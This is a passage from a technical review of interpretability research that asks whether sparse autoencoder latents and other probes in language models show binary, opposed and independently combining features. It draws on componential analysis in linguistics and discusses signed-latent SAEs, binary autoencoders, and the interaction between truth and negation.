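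A privative feature needs only one latent. If most words are non-royal and lie at the same point, the SAE puts its starting point there and covers the royal words with a single latent. Finding one latent for male words and another for female words is weak evidence by itself, because either an opposed dimension or two separate features would produce both latents. The angle between them is better evidence, since it would be about 180° for an opposed dimension and 90° for perpendicular features.

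Training doesn't seem to force either angle. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that latents must satisfy at any optimum of this kind of training. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" satisfy them at any angle, as long as at least half of all tokens belong to none of the categories. The angle between a male latent and a female latent should therefore reflect the hidden states and not only the SAE.

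### Opposite latents in ordinary SAEs

Nearly opposite latents occur in ordinary SAEs, mostly among latents that are active unusually often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied "dense" latents, which are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Each latent has one vector for computing its activation and another for rebuilding the hidden state. For every latent, they looked for a partner whose two vectors pointed the opposite way, and scored the match by multiplying the cosines of the two vector pairs. Most latents that were active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also held in GPT-2 and under a different activation rule.

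To check whether these latents were an artifact of training, Sun and colleagues removed from the hidden states the subspace that the dense latents spanned, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use both sides of these lines, and the SAE splits each line in two. Dorrell's theory predicts this split. When data lie along a single line, the non-negativity constraint produces a dense antipodal pair, which disappears if activations can be negative.

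The ends of some of these lines could be called contraries. Several dense latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, which resembles a gradual opposition between early and late. The combined activation of another pair of latents correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token. *Certain* and *uncertain* are contraries, but here they describe the model's prediction, not the meaning of a word.

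Other pairs are much less like [+male] and [−male], because their meaning seems to change from text to text. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each member of such pairs and asked a language model which member's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs with the clearest effects, the answer was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other passages. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the members may still share some general property that is hard to name.

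Latents that were active less often tended to have lower scores. Many of the features that people can name are active less often, so their latents often lack a nearly opposite partner. This is some evidence against binary contrast as the usual arrangement. However, if one latent responds to *he* and another to *she*, both directions will include whatever pronouns have in common. As with *table* in the earlier example, a large shared component can make the two poles of a perfectly opposed dimension point in broadly the same direction.

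### Dropping the non-negativity constraint

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that non-negativity is an unnecessary assumption that splits concepts such as male and female. Their argument starts from sparse coding, the older problem of rebuilding a vector from a few members of a fixed set of directions. The task is to find the activations that minimise

½|x − b − Σ zᵢdᵢ|² + λR(z),

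where R is a penalty for using too many latents and λ is its weight. A standard algorithm repeatedly takes a step that reduces the error and then adjusts the result for the penalty. If all activations start at zero, a full first step gives uᵢ = dᵢ · (x − b), the position of the hidden state along each direction. The adjustment then finds the activations z that minimise ½|z − u|² + λR(z).

Zhu and colleagues show that a single round of this algorithm is an SAE, once training is free to learn the weights that compute u. The penalty determines the activation rule, and three common rules follow from three penalties:

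| Penalty, with z ≥ 0 | Resulting activation | Name |
|---|---|---|
| proportional to the size of each activation | u − λ if u is above λ, otherwise 0 | ReLU |
| a fixed cost for each active latent | u if u is at least √(2λ), otherwise 0 | JumpReLU |
| at most k active latents | u for the k largest values, with any negative ones set to 0 | TopK |

The JumpReLU threshold, for example, comes from comparing the penalty λ for keeping the activation at u with the error ½u² from setting it to 0. Keeping the activation is worthwhile only if ½u² is at least λ.

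The condition z ≥ 0 is a separate assumption in every row, and sparse coding doesn't need it. Without it, the TopK rule becomes AbsTopK, which keeps the k values furthest from zero and preserves their signs. If u is (3, −5, 1, 2) and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 2, whereas AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5.

Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in *man* or *woman*, and they present a latent that is positive for *man* and negative for *woman*. This signed latent behaves as componential analysis would predict for this pair of words, but it is a single latent that they selected as an illustration. Comparing only two groups is also a weak test. A better test would be easy with signed latents, because they are zero on most tokens and so have a natural neutral point. One could check whether *person* and *parent* leave this latent at zero, and whether *uncle* and *aunt* give it opposite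 signs.

### What AbsTopK improves

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error in most settings. They also ran six tests from SAEBench, a standard set of evaluations for SAEs, at two layers of each model. AbsTopK scored highest in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. For example, it lost at one layer of Pythia-70M and one layer of Qwen3-4B in the tests of whether a few latents are enough to classify a text.

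AbsTopK's advantage was most consistent in two tests that remove latents and measure what information disappears. In one of them, a classifier learns from biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researchers then remove gender latents so that the classifier relies on profession instead. AbsTopK scored higher than the other two designs at all eight layers, with 0.18 to 0.35, compared with 0.15 to 0.29 for the better of the two at each layer. This result is expected if a single signed latent carries both genders, since removing it would remove both at once. However, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) left both tests out of their evaluation in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* because a 2026 audit had questioned the tests' reliability.

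The seventh task was steering Qwen and Gemma to respond more safely to harmful requests. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, an AbsTopK latent raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3. The JumpReLU and TopK latents reached 79.1 and 78.2, and a difference vector computed from labelled examples reached 80.6. The difference vector did slightly better than AbsTopK in the other three settings, but AbsTopK preserved the models' general knowledge at least as well in all four.

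These results could all hold even if the two sides of a latent didn't have opposite meanings. An AbsTopK SAE with 10,000 latents can do whatever a TopK SAE could do with 20,000 latents in exactly opposite pairs, so we should expect it to reduce reconstruction error even if every latent combined two unrelated features. The results make a good practical case for signed latents, but the argument that their two sides have opposite meanings depends on the *man* and *woman* example.

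*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) keeps the coefficients non-negative because earlier work on images had found that this produces parts that add up to a whole, such as the eyes and nose of a face. The paper applies this constraint to the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process each token separately) of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. More than three-quarters of the features responded more strongly to texts about the relevant concept than to neutral texts, and the features steered the models better than ordinary SAEs or difference vectors did.

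Many concepts seem to need only one side. For example, Shafran and colleagues found a feature for the word *resonate*, which has no obvious opposite. But they also steered with the negative of every feature, because some features may suppress a concept instead of promoting it. So even if a feature's coefficient is never negative, the opposite direction may still be meaningful.

### A signed latent with a dead zone

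Wieciech and colleagues wanted one latent to cover contrasts such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". Their design starts from t = d · (x − b), the position of the hidden state along the latent's direction. A gate π = αt + β, with learned α and β, decides whether the latent is active and on which side. The activation is

- g⁺t + m if π is above δ⁺
- g⁻t − m if π is below −δ⁻
- 0 otherwise.

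The thresholds δ⁺ and δ⁻ define a dead zone in which the latent contributes nothing. The gains g⁺ and g⁻ set the strength of each side, and m is a learned offset. The rule also sets the activation to 0 if its sign would not match the gate. The thresholds determine only whether the latent is active, so they don't shrink the activation as the ReLU rule does by subtracting λ. The two sides needed such similar settings that Wieciech and colleagues recommend using one gain and one threshold for both.

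The case for the design is partly a matter of counting. Suppose that an ordinary SAE needs H latents, one for each feature, and that a fraction p of the features come in exactly antipodal pairs. There are pH/2 such pairs, and each needs only one signed latent. The total is

(1 − p)H + pH/2 = H(1 − p/2).

The width halves if every feature has an opposite and falls by 5 per cent if a tenth of them do. Each signed latent adds three parameters to the 2,048 numbers in its direction in the models studied. The design therefore saves parameters if p, the share of features with an opposite, is above 6/2,051, or about 0.3 per cent.

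The argument works on artificial data that contains such pairs. With 128 two-sided axes, 128 signed latents reconstructed the data as accurately as 256 ordinary ones, while 128 ordinary latents had an error about 30 per cent higher. In another toy model, with 16 antipodal pairs represented in two dimensions, signed latents recovered whole pairs when one pair was active at a time, but when two or more were active together, fewer than 5 per cent of pairs ended up on a single latent.

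Wieciech and colleagues then trained SAEs on the middle layers of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, using the hidden state and the outputs of the two components that update it, attention and the MLP. They compared SAEs with 16,384 signed latents to SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 ordinary ones, always with about 64 latents active per token. The table gives the difference in R², the share of the variation that the SAE reproduces. A positive difference means that the signed SAE reproduced more.

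| Model and location | Compared with 32,768 ordinary latents | Compared with 16,384 ordinary latents |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | +0.017 |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Pythia-1B, hidden state | +0.0005 | +0.0001 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | +0.013 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| SmolLM3-3B, hidden state | −0.001 | −0.002 |

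Wieciech and colleagues emphasise that the signed SAE roughly matches an ordinary one of twice the width. But doubling the ordinary SAE's width hardly improved its results, so the comparison can't show that each signed latent can replace two ordinary ones.

The ordinary SAEs also left many latents unused on Pythia's MLP output. Only about 8,600 of the wider one's 32,768 latents were ever active, and the narrower one had about the same number of active latents, while the signed SAE had over 16,300. On Pythia's hidden states, nearly all the latents were active in both the signed SAE and the narrower ordinary one, and the two were equally accurate. So part of the signed SAE's advantage on MLP outputs may come from keeping more latents in use rather than from antipodal pairs in the model.

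Between 8 and 77 per cent of the signed latents in these half-width SAEs were active often enough on both sides for the researchers to measure each side separately. This is well above 0.3 per cent, but it doesn't measure how many features have opposites, because an SAE can also put two unrelated features on one latent. If two features never occur together and their directions have a cosine c of zero or less, the best single line misses a share (1 + c)/2 of their combined squared length. This share is zero when the features are exactly opposite, 10 per cent when c is −0.8, and half when they are perpendicular. Training a signed SAE therefore favours combining any two such features that point in nearly opposite directions, whatever they mean. Networks with fewer dimensions than features may store unrelated features this way, as the toy models of superposition did.

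### A blinded audit of two-sided latents

Wieciech and colleagues first looked at latents with large activations. One latent, which they call their motivating case, was positive in a passage about education reform groups and negative in text about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. Another was positive at the ends of clauses in narrative and expository prose and negative in the middle of dialogue. Both contrasts are recognisable, but few people would call either a pair of opposites.

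They then ran a blinded audit, which is the best available evidence on how often the two sides of a latent are contraries. They sampled 150 signed latents that were active on both sides, 25 from each of the six locations. They fixed the sample before looking at any text, and it covered different levels of activity and of balance between the sides. For each side, they collected the eight passages with the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest.

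Two language-model judges each described the two sides, then classified their relation as a coherent opposition, a shared domain without opposition, two unrelated features, or impossible to determine. The judges weren't told which set of passages was positive. They saw the same kind of material for several comparison groups, including random pairings of sides from different latents.

The judges agreed on coherent opposition in 2 of the 135 consensus cases (1.5 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 4.7 per cent). They found none among the random pairings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The judges considered the two sides unrelated in 64 per cent of cases, almost the same as the 65 per cent for random pairings. This share was similar for 30 AbsTopK latents (59 per cent) and for 30 pairs of ordinary latents that pointed in nearly opposite directions (63 per cent).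 Wieciech and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that their signed latents would do better than random pairings, and the audit didn't support it.

One of the exceptions looks like a real semantic axis. This latent, in Pythia's hidden states, separated plural nouns for concrete, countable things from abstract plural nouns, and both judges independently described it that way.

The judges agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. To test them, the researchers split the passages from one side of a latent into two sets and presented these as if they were its two sides. The judges recognised that the sets were related in only 9 of these 12 cases, but they correctly classified all four clear oppositions that the researchers had added as a further test.

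A bigger limitation is that many latents had no obvious meaning. Both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36 per cent of the signed latents, or about 54 of the 150. Even if we count only those 54, two oppositions would be less than 4 per cent. Contraries could be common in this sample only if the judges missed most of them.

The audit is therefore much better evidence than Zhu and colleagues' example of how often a latent's two sides are opposites. The *man* and *woman* latent shows that a signed SAE can put two contrary words on opposite sides, but the audit found that two-sided latents seldom have opposite meanings on their two sides in models with one to three billion parameters. The audit also tested AbsTopK itself, although in different models and with a different number of active latents. Nearly every AbsTopK latent used both sides, but most of the sampled latents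 combined unrelated features. AbsTopK also reproduced less of the variation in Pythia's MLP output than an ordinary gated SAE did (67 against 71 per cent), so its advantage over TopK and JumpReLU may not extend to other ordinary designs.

### Pushing one latent both ways

Even if the two sides of a latent have unrelated meanings, the model might treat them as opposites when it computes its output. Wieciech and colleagues tested this on 146 of the sampled latents. They set each latent to values between strongly negative and strongly positive and recorded how the log probability of every next token changed. They correlated the changes from the two extremes and reversed the sign to get a score. A score of 1 means that whenever one extreme makes a token more likely, the other makes it proportionally less likely, and a score of −1 means that both extremes have the same pattern of effects.

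| What the researchers pushed | Score |
|---|---|
| one signed latent, average over all locations | 0.83 |
| one AbsTopK latent | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| a random direction, forwards and backwards | −0.49 to −0.35 |
| two ordinary latents in nearly opposite directions | −0.71 to −0.38 |

The averages for the signed latents ranged from 0.52 on SmolLM3's attention output to 0.97 on Pythia's MLP output. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that a single signed latent works as a dial with two directions, but a pair of ordinary latents doesn't.

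Pushing a hidden state a long way in a random direction disrupts the model's predictions, and pushing it the opposite way disrupts them to a similar degree. The model evidently responds more regularly along the directions of the signed latents. But opposite effects on the output don't imply opposite meanings. For a small enough step v, adding −v has almost exactly the reverse effect of adding v, because almost any smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. A latent could also score close to 1 if it made words about cheese more likely in one direction and words about Tuesdays more likely in the other.

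The result for pairs of ordinary latents is harder to interpret. The model receives only the altered hidden state, so the same change has the same effect whether it came from one signed latent or two ordinary ones. If the two directions had been exactly opposite and the pushes equally strong, the pair would have scored the same as a signed latent. The negative scores must come from pairs that weren't quite opposite, from unequal pushes, or from pushes large enough to disrupt the model. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma towards each member of several dense pairs, so the failure doesn't apply to every pair.

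A better control would be to push a single ordinary latent forwards and backwards along its own direction. If that also scored about 0.8, the regular response would be a general property of the directions SAEs learn, including those for one-sided features.

### How the penalty favours whole combinations

Wieciech and colleagues concluded that they should have expected the audit's result, because training only rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. It pairs whichever features are easiest to put on one line, and these only occasionally have opposite meanings that people can name.

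The same incentive can hide componential structure. Suppose that the hidden states fit the componential grid exactly, so that *man* is b + v₁ + v₂, with v₁ and v₂ perpendicular and of length 1. An SAE with one signed latent for sex and another for age needs a total activation of 2 to reconstruct *man*. An SAE with a latent that points at *man* needs only √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty is lower with a separate latent for each of the four words than with two latents for the components. With ten perpendicular components, the totals are 10 and about 3.2. The SAE would need 1,024 latents to cover every combination, but many SAEs have far more.

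Dorrell's theory leads to a similar conclusion for ordinary SAEs. As an SAE gets wider, it divides the data more finely, until in the limit every direction that occurs in the data has its own latent. At an optimum, no latent can be active only when some other latent is active. This rules out having latents for both "human" and "male human", or a component like "rectilinear" in Pitt's analysis of *polygon*, which applies only to things that already have another component. Researchers have seen a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, replaced in a larger SAE by separate latents for digits in base64, letters in base64 and base64 that encodes plain (ASCII) text. Dorrell argues that such splitting results from how SAEs work and isn't evidence that the model lacks the broader category.

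The choice of activation rule, such as TopK or JumpReLU, also determines which concepts an SAE can extract, according to work by Hindupur and colleagues (2025) that Dorrell cites. The training text may matter too. Dorrell found that real SAEs met the conditions for an optimum on text like their training data, but increasingly failed to meet them on less similar text.

The audit therefore estimates how often the two sides of a signed latent are contraries, not how often contraries share a dimension in the model. Estimating the latter would require starting from known contraries. For example, one could look for signed latents close to the direction that Park and colleagues computed from 11 pairs of male and female words. Such a latent should have opposite signs for *uncle* and *aunt* and stay at zero for *parent*, and the same should hold for words that weren't used to choose it. If no single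 latent passed, the next step would be to check whether several together reconstruct the direction, since an SAE may have split one opposed dimension among many more specific latents.

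## Tests of whether features are two-valued and combine independently

A direction with opposed poles can still differ from a linguist's component. Words might spread out along it instead of gathering at two points, or its contribution might depend on which other features are present. Researchers have mostly tested for two values by reducing hidden states to bits and measuring how much information survives. Independence can be tested more directly, using only four groups of texts.

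### An autoencoder whose latents are on or off

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, trained an autoencoder in which every latent is either 0 or 1. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, replaces every negative result with 0 and every other result with 1, and rebuilds the hidden state as

x ≈ b + Σ zₖvₖ, with each zₖ equal to 0 or 1.

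This is the equation for the componential grid, with 0 and 1 in place of −1 and +1. A binary latent adds either a fixed amount of its direction or nothing, whereas a latent in an ordinary SAE can add varying amounts.

Besides reconstruction error, training penalises latents for being unpredictable and for switching on and off together. The design therefore builds in two values, additive contributions and uncorrelated latents, so the evidence has to come from how well the result fits a real model. Cho and colleagues first checked the method on artificial data, made by adding up random selections of perpendicular directions, and it correctly measured the information in that data. Such data fits the equation exactly, so this check tests the autoencoder but provides no evidence about language models.

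Cho and colleagues then trained it on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and compared it with a TopK SAE. A language model looked for a common theme in the texts that activated each latent, then judged whether new examples fitted the theme. A latent's score is the share of new examples that fitted. Any latent scoring above zero counts as interpretable, which is a lenient standard.

| Model and layer | Interpretable latents, binary | Interpretable latents, TopK | Average score, binary | Average score, TopK |
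|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 2,449 | 2,763 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 3,624 | 2,542 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 4,140 | 2,684 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 3,971 | 2,004 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 6,805 | 2,508 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

The binary autoencoder usually found a larger number of interpretable latents, but their average score was lower at every layer. Cho and colleagues attribute the lower scores to complex or vague features that are hard to describe.

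The scoring also interprets only the less common value of most latents, so it does not test whether the more common value has a meaning of its own. A bit has no strength, so Cho and colleagues rank latents by how far each bit is from its average. A latent that is on for 5 per cent of texts is 0.95 from its average when on and 0.05 when off, so the judge sees texts where it is on. For a latent that is on for 95 per cent of texts, the judge sees texts where it is off.

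The bits compressed one collection of hidden states from about 16.7 gigabytes to between 0.14 and 0.27 gigabytes, depending on the layer and settings. However, the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt hidden states was only 0.68 to 0.86, so the compression lost a good deal of information.

Even perfect compression wouldn't show that the features have two values, because several binary latents can together reproduce a feature with more. Suppose a model records temperature at eight evenly spaced positions along one line. Seven binary latents with the same direction can reproduce all eight values exactly if each switches on at a higher temperature than the last and stays on above it.

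Cho and colleagues expect something similar with continuous attributes such as colour. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the number of active latents rose from 3,012 at layer 5 to 6,120 at layer 14. They suggest that later layers may contain more continuous features, which the autoencoder splits into several bits. If so, a large number of binary latents is partly a sign that the model's own features aren't binary.

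A more direct test would be to plot where many texts fall along a latent's direction before converting those positions to 0 or 1. A two-valued feature should produce two clusters with few texts between them, whereas a graded one should have no gap.

### Keeping only the signs

Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* makes the bolder claim that the individual coordinates of a hidden state already work as independent binary registers. On this view, each coordinate's sign encodes content and its magnitude encodes confidence, so finding features doesn't require training an autoencoder.

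The main test replaces every coordinate of the final hidden state with +1 or −1, then computes the model's next-token prediction. The table shows how often the correct token remained among the top predictions for 200 prompts. The rate was 99.5 or 100 per cent with unaltered hidden states and 0 with randomly rearranged signs.

| Model | Top 1, all signs | Top 5, all signs | Top 5, signs of the 800 largest coordinates |
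|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 56.5% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 49.0% | 72.0% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5% | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5% | 59.5% | 77.0% |

Signs preserve most of the direction of almost any long vector, which makes this result less surprising. If the coordinates are independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, the cosine between the vector and its signs is √(2/π), or about 0.80, even though the coordinates have no meaning. The same is true after a random rotation, which mixes all the coordinates. A useful control would be to rotate the hidden states at random, take the signs, and rotate back. If predictions survived equally well, the original coordinates would have no special status.

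The last column is also evidence against two values. Keeping only the 800 largest coordinates improves the predictions, and the resulting code has three values: plus, minus and blank. Jakobson used blanks in much the same way for features that a phoneme didn't need.

Nalagatla also tested whether sign patterns identify 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, using 50 example tokens for each. The test measures AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random token from the rest of the vocabulary, so 0.5 is chance. The best single coordinate for a category had an average AUC of 0.77 to 0.84, depending on the model. Scoring tokens by how many coordinates had the expected sign raised this to between 0.975 and 0.993.

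An AUC of 0.80 for a single sign means that the coordinate is positive 60 percentage points more often inside the category than outside it, for example for 90 per cent of animals and 30 per cent of everything else. Such a coordinate isn't [+animal], because most tokens with a positive sign would be something else. The category becomes recognisable only when many coordinates are combined, as in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's sign patterns, which have meaning as a whole but not sign by sign.

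A search without labels started from random tokens, compared their nearest neighbours, and found features that used about 600 to 2,800 coordinates each. It succeeded from all 1,500 starting points in every model. Nalagatla inspected a sample and found that the top tokens were usually similar in meaning or sound. But because the search never failed, its success is little evidence of which features the models use.

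The evidence for independence is that the sign of one coordinate barely helps predict the sign of another. The average mutual information between two signs was at most about 0.005 bits, where 1 bit would mean that either sign determines the other. But this average could miss dependence that occurs only on rare tokens. For example, a pattern for animals could set hundreds of signs at once and barely change the average, because so few tokens refer to animals.

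Pairs of features can also be independent when larger groups are not. Suppose two signs are set by separate coin tosses and a third is their product. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. Truth and negation have this structure.

### A test with four groups

The standard way to detect such dependence is a factorial experiment, which varies two features separately and includes every combination. The mean hidden states of the four resulting groups give the interaction vector w, as *man*, *woman*, *boy* and *girl* did in the first section. The features factorise if w is zero.

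This condition differs from statistical independence. *Male* and *royal* could often occur together in text and still contribute separately to every hidden state, in which case w would be zero.

Measured values of w are never exactly zero. If each group has n texts and each of the d coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation σ, chance alone gives w a length of about σ√(d/(4n)), or 3.2σ for 100 texts per group and 4,096 coordinates. Researchers therefore need to compare the length of w with the lengths they get after shuffling the labels, and with the lengths of the two features' own directions.

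Speech sounds would suit this test because linguists' binary features are best established there. Voicing and place of articulation combine independently in a speech model if, subtracting the model's representations, /b/ − /p/ equals /d/ − /t/. The test might also distinguish between the two analyses of French consonants that Dresher thinks we can't choose between by logic. If features for broad place and for stopping the airflow combine independently, /p/ − /f/ should match /t/ − /s/. We would have no reason to expect a match if the model represents only each consonant's exact place. However, a match could also come from the acoustics, since /f/ and /s/ both involve noisy airflow.

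### Truth and negation

The best-studied interaction in language models is between whether a statement is true and whether it contains a negation. Researchers noticed it because classifiers trained to separate true from false affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) used a factorial design to explain the failure.

They used statements on six topics, including the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the classes of animals, and made a negated version of each by inserting *not*. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each statement, in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, and fitted

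x ≈ μ + τt_G + τp·t_P.

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Each topic has separate means μ for its affirmative and negated statements, so μ already includes the effect of negation itself. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P, which is multiplied by τp, is the interaction vector w. Some later papers call t_P the "polarity direction", but it doesn't simply separate affirmative from negated statements.

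If truth and negation combined independently, t_P would be zero. Instead, t_P separated true from false statements almost perfectly, but in the reverse order when the statements were negated. On topics that Bürger and colleagues had left out of the fit, its AUC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The general direction t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds, with an AUC of 0.98 across all the statements.

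To find how many directions represent truth, they subtracted each group's mean activation, averaged the activations for true and false statements separately on each topic, and applied principal component analysis. Two components explained more than 60 per cent of the remaining variance and closely matched t_G and t_P, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97. Adding German translations and statements joined by *and* or *or* produced no prominent third component. Gemma, Mistral and other Llama models had a similar pair of directions.

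The product has a simple meaning in these statements:

| Statement | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | Product (τp) | Do city and country match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | + | + | + | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | − | + | − | no |
| Paris is not in Australia. | + | − | − | no |
| Paris is not in France. | − | − | + | yes |

The product is positive exactly when the city and the country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains *not*. Call this feature m, for match. Since m = τp, it follows that τ = mp, and we can rewrite the formula as

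x ≈ μ + m·t_P + mp·t_G.

Match now has its own direction, and truth is the interaction between match and polarity. The fitted vectors are the same under both descriptions, so we can't use the data to determine which is right. Whether two features interact depends partly on which two we choose to start with, much as the French consonants can be described with more than one set of features.

If the model has separate vectors for truth, match and negation, choosing two of them as the basic features never removes the interaction completely. Any two of these features determine the third, so the one we leave out becomes the interaction. This probably explains the three perpendicular directions that Schouten and Bloem found in similar data.

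### How the interaction changes from layer to layer

A classifier trained on affirmative statements learns roughly the direction t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the step from false to true is 2(t_G − t_P). The separation along the classifier's direction is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G is longer than t_P, the classifier also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it labels true ones false.

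All three cases occur in the same model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both directions across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 per cent, and by the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. Classifiers trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUC near 0 on negated ones from layer 4 to layer 10, but worked well on them in the middle layers.

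Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions in *Truth is Universal* belongs to a transitional stage of processing. The match feature suggests that this may be a transition from representing whether the city and country match to representing whether the whole statement is true. The model mostly represents the match in early layers and the truth of the statement in later ones, and each is nearly independent of negation in those layers. The interaction is large in between, where the model represents both. A study of one layer could therefore find that the features are nearly independent or that they interact, depending on the layer.

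Other models also have both directions, though not necessarily at the same depth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used the four-group design on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on negated ones. The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415. If those two directions are equally long, the interaction is about 1.6 times as long as the general truth direction.

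*Social Priors* (2026) applied *Truth is Universal*'s method to layer 49 of the much larger Qwen3-32B and found a general direction with an AUC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. One direction can therefore separate true from false statements of both kinds, but this does not show that the interaction has disappeared, because t_G can separate them perfectly even when t_P is large. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of classifier. Poulis and colleagues' evidence suggests that the layer matters too.

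Truth also interacts with subject matter. After Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P, they could still separate true from false statements about cities, but with a direction that failed on other topics. Vicidomini found a similar limit using pairs of affirmative statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". On 45 pairs of common facts, a single direction reached an AUC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a classifier that could use the whole hidden state. On a mixture of two more varied data sets, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. The wider gap on the mixture is consistent with a truth direction that changes with the type of fact, though the mixture is also harder for such a small model.

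Negation seems to combine more freely with language. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) takes a negation direction from English sentences and uses it to add or remove negation in four languages. Adding negation worked in 48 to 100 per cent of cases and removing it in 77 to 99 per cent, depending on the model and language. In the three models where the direction transferred best, both rates were at least 88 per cent in the languages other than English. So one negation direction works in several languages. However, success rates don't measure w, and a moderate interaction between negation and language could still leave most outputs correct.

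### Looking for interactions between many features

Testing every pair of features separately would be impractical. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, instead trained a network to predict what an SAE leaves out. The SAE had 50,000 latents and used hidden states from layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B. The second network predicts its errors from a weighted sum of the latents' activations and a sum over products of pairs,

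Σ fᵢfⱼ(vᵢ ⊙ vⱼ), over all pairs i < j,

where fᵢ is the activation of latent i, vᵢ is a learned vector and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each product contributes only when both latents are active, so this is the many-feature version of an interaction.

The second network reduced the SAE's error by 23 per cent, but only 4.5 per cent of its correction came from the products, so interactions look small in this model. However, the products can miss an interaction if the SAE has a separate latent for the combination. For example, if *queen* contributes something that neither femaleness nor royalty predicts, a latent for *queen* can supply it. The 4.5 per cent may therefore underestimate how much features interact.

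Claflin also ran a factorial experiment with texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral. A further SAE divided the second network's internal activity into 7,500 "integration features", and one of them, number 4022, responded most strongly to the differences between the four groups. Claflin set this feature to various levels and measured the effect on four sets of words:

| | Less emotional | More emotional |
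|---|---|---|
| Formal | *perhaps*, *therefore*, *consequently* | *profoundly*, *devastated*, *extraordinary* |
| Casual | *yeah*, *basically*, *whatever* | *totally*, *literally*, *absolutely* |

The feature affected the casual, emotional words differently from the other three sets, which produced a statistically significant interaction between formality and emotion (p = 0.027). A feature that hadn't responded to the four kinds of text showed no such pattern, and neither did the part of the network without products.

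The result is suggestive at best. The p-value is not very small for a feature selected as the most responsive of 7,500, and the word sets differ in more than formality and emotion. For example, *literally* and *absolutely* are intensifiers, while *devastated* describes a feeling. The experiment also measures changes in the model's output, which could show an interaction even if formality and emotion combine additively in the hidden state.

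### Splitting features into smaller ones

If latents are combinations of components, it should be possible to break them down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents instead of on hidden states. The meta-SAE decomposed a latent for Einstein into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

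This closely resembles Katz's analysis of *bachelor*, but none of Einstein's components belongs to a pair of opposites. The decomposition also depends on the size of the meta-SAE, since a larger one could have a single latent for Einstein. Bolinger raised a similar objection to semantic markers.

Larger SAEs often split general features, as in the base64 example. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) describe a less obvious problem in which a specific latent absorbs part of a general one. For example, a latent that appears to mean "starts with S" can stay inactive on some words that start with S, because a more specific latent for the word already includes the first letter in its direction.

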